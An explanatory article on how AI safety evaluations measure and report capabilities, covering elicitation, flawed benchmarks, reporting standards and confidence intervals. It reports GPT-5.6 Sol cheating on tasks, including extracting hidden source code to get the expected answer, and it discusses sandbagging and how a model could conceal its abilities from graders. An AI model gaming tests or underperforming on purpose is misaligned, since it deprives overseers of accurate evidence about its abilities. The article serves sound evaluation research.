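# How AI safety evaluations report capability forecasts and single-benchmark results

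## What evaluation reports measure and what they claim

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in an area that matters for public safety, such as breaking into computer systems, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or doing AI research with little human help. An evaluation report gives the results of these tests and draws conclusions from them. Some conclusions concern the model as tested. Others concern how dangerous the model would be if other people used it, or what next year's models will be able to do, neither of which any test measures directly.

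### Who publishes the reports and who relies on them

The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) publish system cards, which report a model's test results and the company's own safety judgements. Outside testers check some of this work. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, specialises in measuring how much models can do on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did twelve in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement. It takes no payment for the work, but developers supply access and usage.

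The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government testing body, describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares many models over time and publishes the trends. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by a large group of governments, mostly summarises other people's results for policymakers.

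Developers use evaluation results mainly to make decisions about release and safeguards. Several large developers have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers assess a model against these thresholds. If a new model consistently scores below one that the developer already considers safe, that comparison may be enough. For a stronger model, the developer tests for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique for a would-be bioweapon maker. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate the attack by having novices work through the core steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model helps.

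Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets its limits. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

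The headline number is usually a point estimate, the single best value for a quantity, given without its uncertainty. A careful report adds a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. What counts as a repeat can differ between reports. The intervals in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) concern a repeat with an entirely new set of tasks, so they don't cover what a better harness might have added. For forecasts, calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about seventy of them happen.

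### From a score to a forecast

Reports often run four claims together:

1. The model scored X on these tasks.
2. The model has ability Y.
3. The model is above, or below, a capability threshold.
4. Later models will reach level Z by a certain date.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer gives a new model 100 cybersecurity tasks, each a small server with a planted flaw, and the model breaks into 62 of them. The score claim is "62% on this benchmark." In making this claim, the developer assumes that the scoring rule counted the right things, that the model hadn't seen the answers in training, and that it didn't trick the scorer.

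Even a claim this plain can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a changelog that corrects its account of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The first version charted scores from the public test set, which Anthropic has replaced with scores from a semi-private one. It also stated that Anthropic trained only on the public training puzzles, but the training data included public test puzzles too. The corrected scores remain valid because they come from puzzles outside the training data, but the first version misinformed readers about the test conditions.

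"This model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary servers" is an ability claim. The developer making it assumes that the 100 planted flaws are representative of flaws in real servers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a 60% score on a standard test set predicts a similar score on more questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from a test set. Biology evaluations have the same problem. AISI finds that question-and-answer benchmarks are easy to deploy but hard to interpret, while experiments that directly test whether a model helps a person with a scientific task are much easier to interpret but slow and expensive.

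What counts as an ability is also somewhat vague. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, by which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Under this definition, a score records performance, and evaluators must infer the ability from it. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability, criticizes most evaluators for skipping this step and treating the score as the ability.

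Suppose the developer's policy sets a threshold at "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and the developer has decided in advance that any score under 90% puts a model below it. The model's 62% score then puts it below the threshold. But the 90% cutoff may be a poor translation of the policy's wording. The conclusion also requires that success at the test task be necessary for success at the dangerous task, a condition Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make explicit in *Declare and Justify*. A model that is poor at finding flaws in servers but good at talking employees out of their passwords would violate this condition, because it would get into the network anyway.

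Last comes the forecast. The developer's previous model, a year older, scored 38%. That is a gain of 24 points in a year, the threshold is another 28 points away, and 28/24 is about 1.17 years, so the developer predicts a crossing in fourteen months. The prediction assumes that two models make a trend and that the trend will go on. It also inherits every earlier assumption. If a better harness lifts the same model from 62% to 80%, then at 24 points a year the wait falls from fourteen months to five, although the model hasn't changed. (The older model would probably gain from the new harness too, which would alter the pace, and the developer would have to rerun it to find out.)

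Real reports mix the claims in less obvious ways. METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model is estimated to complete half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a point estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

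METR considers none of these numbers robust. It still concludes that the model falls short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning may well be good, and METR is open about it. The 11.3-hour figure hardly supports the conclusion, though a reader who sees the two together will naturally assume it does.

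Claims about later models don't always come with a date. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR started from its earlier finding that "further incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models that copy themselves and run out of control. It then judged the new model to be such an increment, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The earlier finding was a forecast, and which models it covers depends on how large a step still counts as incremental.

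### Why a test sets a floor and not a ceiling

A model that breaks into a server without cheating has shown that it can break into that server, and later test results don't change that. A failure is weaker evidence because the model may have the ability but have been given a poor prompt, no debugger or too little time. It may also have refused on safety grounds or deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to check for refusals and sandbagging before they interpret a low score as limited capability. A failure is therefore evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that evaluators elicited its best performance.

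Elicitation can change a model's score enormously. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model initially exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of flaw. With a new harness from a project named Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Most gains are smaller, but AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

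Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Further training, a better harness or a new way of using the model could turn any failure into a success, and the model might even learn a missing skill from material in its prompt.

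*Declare and Justify* makes a separate case against forecasting. Developers hope for warning from precursor abilities, milder skills that appear before the dangerous ones, but the gap between the two may be shorter than the time between rounds of tests. Both may also arrive together because one underlying advance produced them. The paper adds that a good track record could earn forecasters some trust, but that none existed in 2024.

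Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalizes the lower-bound argument mathematically by analyzing the grader instead of the model. Suppose a model can draw every distinction its grader can, plus some finer ones. It can answer as if it could draw only the grader's distinctions, and its answers won't reveal the difference. A model that misses one of the grader's distinctions can't fake it, so a thorough grader will catch the shortfall. Passing therefore establishes a lower bound on the distinctions a model can draw, but not an upper bound. Raising that lower bound requires a grader that can draw finer distinctions, not harder prompting. The theorem shows what a model could hide if it concealed its ability perfectly, but it isn't evidence that today's models do so.

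The argument's logic is hard to fault, but how much it matters in practice depends on the danger. For misuse by people, a developer needs to know what attackers could get the model to do, not the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish this if they were better at elicitation than the attackers, for instance because they had access to a version without safety training, but they doubt that current evaluations do so. The argument applies in full to a model that acts on its own and has abilities no human tester has found.

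### What evaluators have changed

Evaluators have responded in part by improving elicitation. AISI's protocol calls for researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and record negative as well as positive results. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for fewer, deeper tests. Estimating an average score requires a large sample, but evaluators who want to find the best a model can do can run a handful of tasks and intervene by hand when a CAPTCHA or a crashed server blocks the model.

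Sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, needs a different check. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results could mislead. In Mahran's terms, the reasoning is a second channel, and it helps only where it reveals something that the answers don't.

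Benchmark saturation has made it harder to argue that a model's ability falls below a given ceiling. Testers can bracket a model's ability only if their suite includes tasks the model fails, as the newsletter Understanding AI explained when covering Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member's personal post, estimates that fixing this with 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people working through every task for comparison, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

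According to the same post, Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests that had ruled out a higher risk level for earlier models. Anthropic then asked sixteen of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. An opinion survey of staff is evidence, but it is much weaker than a measured limit on the model's capabilities, and outsiders have reason to be wary of it. Separately, METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model was very low.

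METR has also tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. This gave METR evidence that no benchmark provides. The exercise also depends on the companies' goodwill. A company could leave without public notice, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to its assessment.

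Researchers have only partly answered Barnett and Thiergart's complaint about forecasting. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several candidate curves to past data and compares how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. This begins to supply the missing track record for broad measures of progress, but it doesn't show when a particular dangerous ability will appear, which was the harder part of the complaint.

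Even with these changes, failing a test does not prove that a capability is absent. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) acknowledges this and recommends a simpler step, which is for developers to publish each capability result as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the developer did and didn't test.

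## Stating the conditions under which a score was obtained

A capability result works as a lower bound only for a reader who knows how the testers got it. Take the hypothetical developer whose model broke into 62 of 100 servers. A full statement of that score might run as follows:

> The model broke into 62 of the 100 servers in version 2 of our task set. For each server, it had a terminal, a debugger, up to two million tokens, and one attempt. A script checked whether it had retrieved a planted file. We tested the release version with its safeguards on, and it refused four tasks. Solutions to two tasks were online before we trained the model. It cheated on three tasks, which we count as failures. Professional security testers, given eight hours per server, broke into 80. Our own staff ran the test.

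(Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, many about as long as a short word.) Changing any of these conditions could change the score of 62 or how a reader should interpret it.

### How each condition matters

Two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects for models to fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs only the 484 that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Epoch also made a major upgrade to its harness for this benchmark in February 2026, so if a model scored higher in March than its predecessor did in January, some of the gain may come from the harness.

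The token budget matters most on long problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics questions that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* requires a model that reaches 660,000 tokens to answer in its next message, and ends the conversation at a million. A model that needed 800,000 tokens to finish its argument would probably score zero on that problem, the same as a model that couldn't start it.

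The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The same model's score on the same task could therefore be reported as 30% (the mean) or 83% (best of five). An attacker who can retry easily and see whether an attempt worked would have a success rate close to 83%, while the rate for one who will be caught after the first failure would be 30%.

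A grader can be too lenient or too strict. SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code by running automated tests on it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that had passed those tests. As the title indicates, the maintainers would have rejected many of these changes. A pass on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the project would accept the code.

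Safeguards usually lower a dangerous-capability score because the model refuses some tasks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that reporting only results with safeguards on understates how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them. Leaked answers raise the score, because a model that saw the solutions during training may pass by recalling them rather than by using the skill being tested.

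A human baseline affects how readers interpret a score. "Above the human average" could mean above undergraduates given ten minutes or specialists given a week, and McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports don't specify which.

Who ran the test matters partly because developers and outsiders rarely use the same set-up. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* and its comments recount that OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for its model o3-mini, while Epoch's own run of the model at high effort got 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power per question or a different selection of questions, but it couldn't tell which because it didn't fully know OpenAI's methods.

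### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are for the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish online but has to send to developers' servers to test their models.

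The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings of reasoning effort:

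| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". That hardly matters in the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie within about three points of each other. In the Standard harness, scores vary by 45 points across effort settings, and Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run without averaging, so a reader can't tell how much of this variation is chance. The policy also caps a semi-private run at $10,000, and every cost in the table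 is higher. ARC Prize may have had good reason to make an exception, but explaining it beside the scores would have helped.

Astra's score of 62.7% is the one to compare with other companies' models, because the Standard harness treats all models alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the same harness, so the gain from Sol to Astra is about 55 points. Many readers instead saw a gain of 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how this comparison spread widely, including in The Next Web's own launch coverage.

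OpenAI had objected to the generic harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff explain that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with these settings, because they best match how its products work. (The 38.3% is the nearest thing to a partner for Astra's 99.9%, but it comes from the public tasks and from OpenAI's own version of the harness, so the match is loose.)

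ARC Prize uses a plain harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, without the intelligence of the people who built a system around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is a strong argument against harnesses written for particular games, but a much weaker one against the Provider Adapter, whose memory features aren't specific to any game. For a safety evaluator who wants to know what Astra can do for its users, 99.9% is the better lower bound, and a report that gave only the comparable 62.7% would badly understate what the model can do.

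ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but that figure isn't comparable with the 62.7% score, because the ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as completion. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with the median among the people who finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% by this measure. The two human figures don't conflict, because people can solve every game but the average person doesn't finish them all efficiently. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but its 48% estimate is more useful than the 100% figure for judging the 62.7%.

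### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Testers who catch a model cheating can count the attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and cheats on 20. Of the other 80, it solves 50 and fails 30. Its score is 50% under the first rule, 62.5% (50 out of 80) under the second and 70% under the third.

A time horizon can change much more, because METR fits it to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and few of those tasks are very long. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under these three rules were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The last is about 24 times the first, which comes from METR's standard rule. The interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (about five and a half years of full-time work).

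METR considers none of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, and it counts each detected attempt as a failure, although the model might have been able to do the task honestly. The 71-hour figure is based on too little data, because excluding the cheating attempts left none at several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this strong. The 270-hour figure is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and it includes credit for work the model didn't do. METR detected cheating at a higher rate for Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness, but it believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect this rate.

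The standard rule is the most defensible of the three for a lower bound on honest work, because it gives credit only for tasks the model appears to have completed properly. It is a poor guide to the upper end. A report that gave only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would hide the larger uncertainty, which comes from the choice of scoring rule and is not included in the interval.

METR fell back on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged from them that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That is reasonable, but OpenAI is the company under assessment, and the harness, effort and treatment of cheating behind its scores matter as much as those behind METR's own.

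METR is also unusually frank about its relationship with OpenAI, which gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports changing no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers should be told these terms as well as the fact that METR ran the test.

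### Faulty tasks

All the conditions so far concern how testers ran the tasks. The tasks can also be flawed, and then even a perfectly documented score is misleading.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name (35.5%). In other cases, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for (18.8%).

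That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, a failure rate of about one problem in five. If all 82 faulty problems were among the failures, the model failed only about one sound problem in thirty.

It probably wasn't doing that well, because leaked answers raised scores. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had a model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Readers can roughly estimate how much the faulty tests lower a score,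 but not how much the leaks raise it.

The audit was itself biased towards finding overly strict tests, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed. Lax tests, which let wrong solutions pass, would mostly be among the 362 problems that it didn't audit.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, after frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter that read the tasks and the models' attempts flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

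If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes will be incomplete fixes that lax tests let through. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found them in 4.1%. Other passes may be lucky guesses at unstated requirements, and some may be copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying existing solutions.

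*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which found that between 15% and 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure of 30% may be higher partly because it also includes tasks that can be passed too easily.

Such errors can take a long time to find, as FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI first rechecked a random sample of its problems and found errors in about one in twenty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. In the corrected version, released on June 12, 2026, Epoch fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

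According to Epoch's posts, collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. This would be expected if the errors hurt every model about equally. Claims that one model is better at mathematics than another therefore mostly still hold, but a claim about how much of FrontierMath a model can solve needs to state the benchmark version. A chart that joins old scores to new ones would show progress that partly comes from Epoch's corrections.

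Reports of these scores should also state who had access to the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but it means that scores for OpenAI's models don't come with the same assurances as scores for its rivals' models.

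### Reporting standards

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, so far only for chemical and biological benchmarks. Researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute GovAI, among others, drafted it with advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so only 23 apply to, for example, a test with an automated grader and a human baseline.

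Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a full point. For the number of tasks, the minimum is to state how many the model attempted. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it must also give the original number and explain how it chose the subset to get full credit. For the criterion on what a score can prove, the hypothetical developer with its 90% cutoff would get half a point for stating that a low score is strong evidence against the dangerous ability. To get the full point, it would have to state the 90% cutoff, justify it, and say whether it chose the figure before or after running the test, because a cutoff chosen afterwards can always be set just above the model's score.

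The last group of questions is the most relevant to forecasts. Developers are asked what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, how they expect models to perform in the near future, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the model report, so a human baseline published in a separate paper gets no credit. They also grade only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a worthless test. A high STREAM score therefore doesn't show that a test is good, though a full description at least lets outsiders see when one is worthless.

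A serious objection to this disclosure is that the details of a dangerous-capability test may help someone misuse the model. A sample question about modifying a pathogen could contain useful information, and a published result could draw an attacker's attention to a method they hadn't considered. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is.

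This seems right for sample questions, answers and some elicitation methods. But readers must then trust the third party, so they need to know what the developer could have stopped it from publishing, as they do with METR and Sol. The objection also covers only part of the list, because it is hard to see how an attacker would gain from learning that a model had five attempts per question or that the developer's own staff graded the answers.

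*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that gathers published results for all kinds of benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. The system identifies each score by a full path instead of just a benchmark name. For example, "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy result, published by Artificial Analysis, on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family. Each card also shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other reports. The cards set no minimum or full-credit standard and give no grades.

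Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The records for 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, most often the token limit. For half of the 635 benchmarks, the documentation covered about a tenth or less of the items the researchers look for. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained, on average, none of the basic settings, and the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them.

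These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. The system draws on databases, leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, so it may be missing a token limit that a developer reported on page 90 of a system card. The counts also don't measure compliance with STREAM, which covers a much narrower kind of test and has different criteria.

For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers have no second result to check it against. Of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same measure, 51.9% contained scores that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. The system ignores sampling error, so some of these gaps are due to chance. Others are due to differences in set-up, and nobody can work out how much each contributes without knowing the settings.

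## Calculating the error bar on a single score

If the hypothetical developer ran its test again, the model probably wouldn't break into exactly 62 servers. It might fail on a server it got into last time, and a different 100 servers might be easier or harder for it. An error bar estimates how much this kind of chance could have changed the score. It doesn't cover faults in the test, and it usually leaves out the analyst's modelling choices, which can matter even more for a time horizon.

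### The standard error

If a model passes a share p of n pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one repeat of the test to the next. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 62 out of 100 servers, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the margin is 9.5 points and the interval runs from 52.5% to 71.5%. Halving that margin would take 400 servers, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of servers.

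The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve. According to the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, even if each result can only be 0 or 1. AI evaluations often have too few tasks for this to hold, or tasks that aren't independent.

While working at Anthropic, Miller set out this approach for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, infinitely large population of similar questions, and the interval estimates the model's average score over that population. Nobody draws tasks this way, so the interval can't show how the model would do on a kind of server that the developer left out.

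*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The formula above gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed rather than chosen at random. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, points out. Safety claims usually require generalized accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the developer's servers.

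### Small sets and scores near 100%

A model that solves 49 of 50 tasks scores 98%, and the usual formula gives an interval from 94% to 102%. If it solves all 50, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail a similar task. Both faults arise because the formula calculates the spread as though the observed score were the true rate.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by considering every possible true rate and keeping those that would make the observed score unsurprising. Suppose the true rate is 90%. Scores on 50 tasks would then have a standard error of 4.2 points, so 98% would be 1.9 standard errors too high. That is just inside the limit of 1.96, and 90% stays in the interval. With a true rate of 89%, the observed score would be slightly more than 2 standard errors away, so 89% is out. Solving for the two ends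 gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 49 of 50, the Wilson interval is about 90% to 99.6%, and for 50 of 50 it is 93% to 100%. For 62 of 100 it is 52% to 71%, almost the same as before. The choice of formula matters most for small sets and extreme scores, which are common in safety testing. If a model fails all ten runs at a dangerous task, the interval for its success rate is 0% to 28%, so ten failures are weak evidence that it would always fail, even in the same harness.

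The interval also helps with capability thresholds. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, gives the example of a 25% threshold, where a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%. A point estimate alone gives no guidance there. At a score of 62%, our hypothetical developer, with its 90% cutoff, need not worry much about sampling error. If the model had scored 86 out of 100, the Wilson interval would run from 78% to 91%, and a cautious developer would have to allow that the model's true score might be above the cutoff.

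### Three runs out of ten, then six

AISI built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version (checkpoint) of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

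The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap over a wide range, so the results don't establish that the success rate doubled in a month.

Fisher's exact test compares the two checkpoints directly. If they were equally good, the nine successes in the twenty runs would fall at random between the two groups of ten, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes, rather than 6, to bring p below the conventional 0.05. With the same two success rates over thirty runs each, p would have been about 0.04.

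A p of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good, though. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that Fisher's test is too conservative with little data and recommends a Bayesian calculation. The calculation first treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each checkpoint, then updates on the runs. For these results, it gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint is better. This is compatible with the p of 0.37 because the 90% includes improvements too small to matter, and the starting assumption assigns zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal.

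The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. So the newer checkpoint is probably better, but these runs give little idea by how much. They don't show whether it is better than its rivals either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics who consider GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

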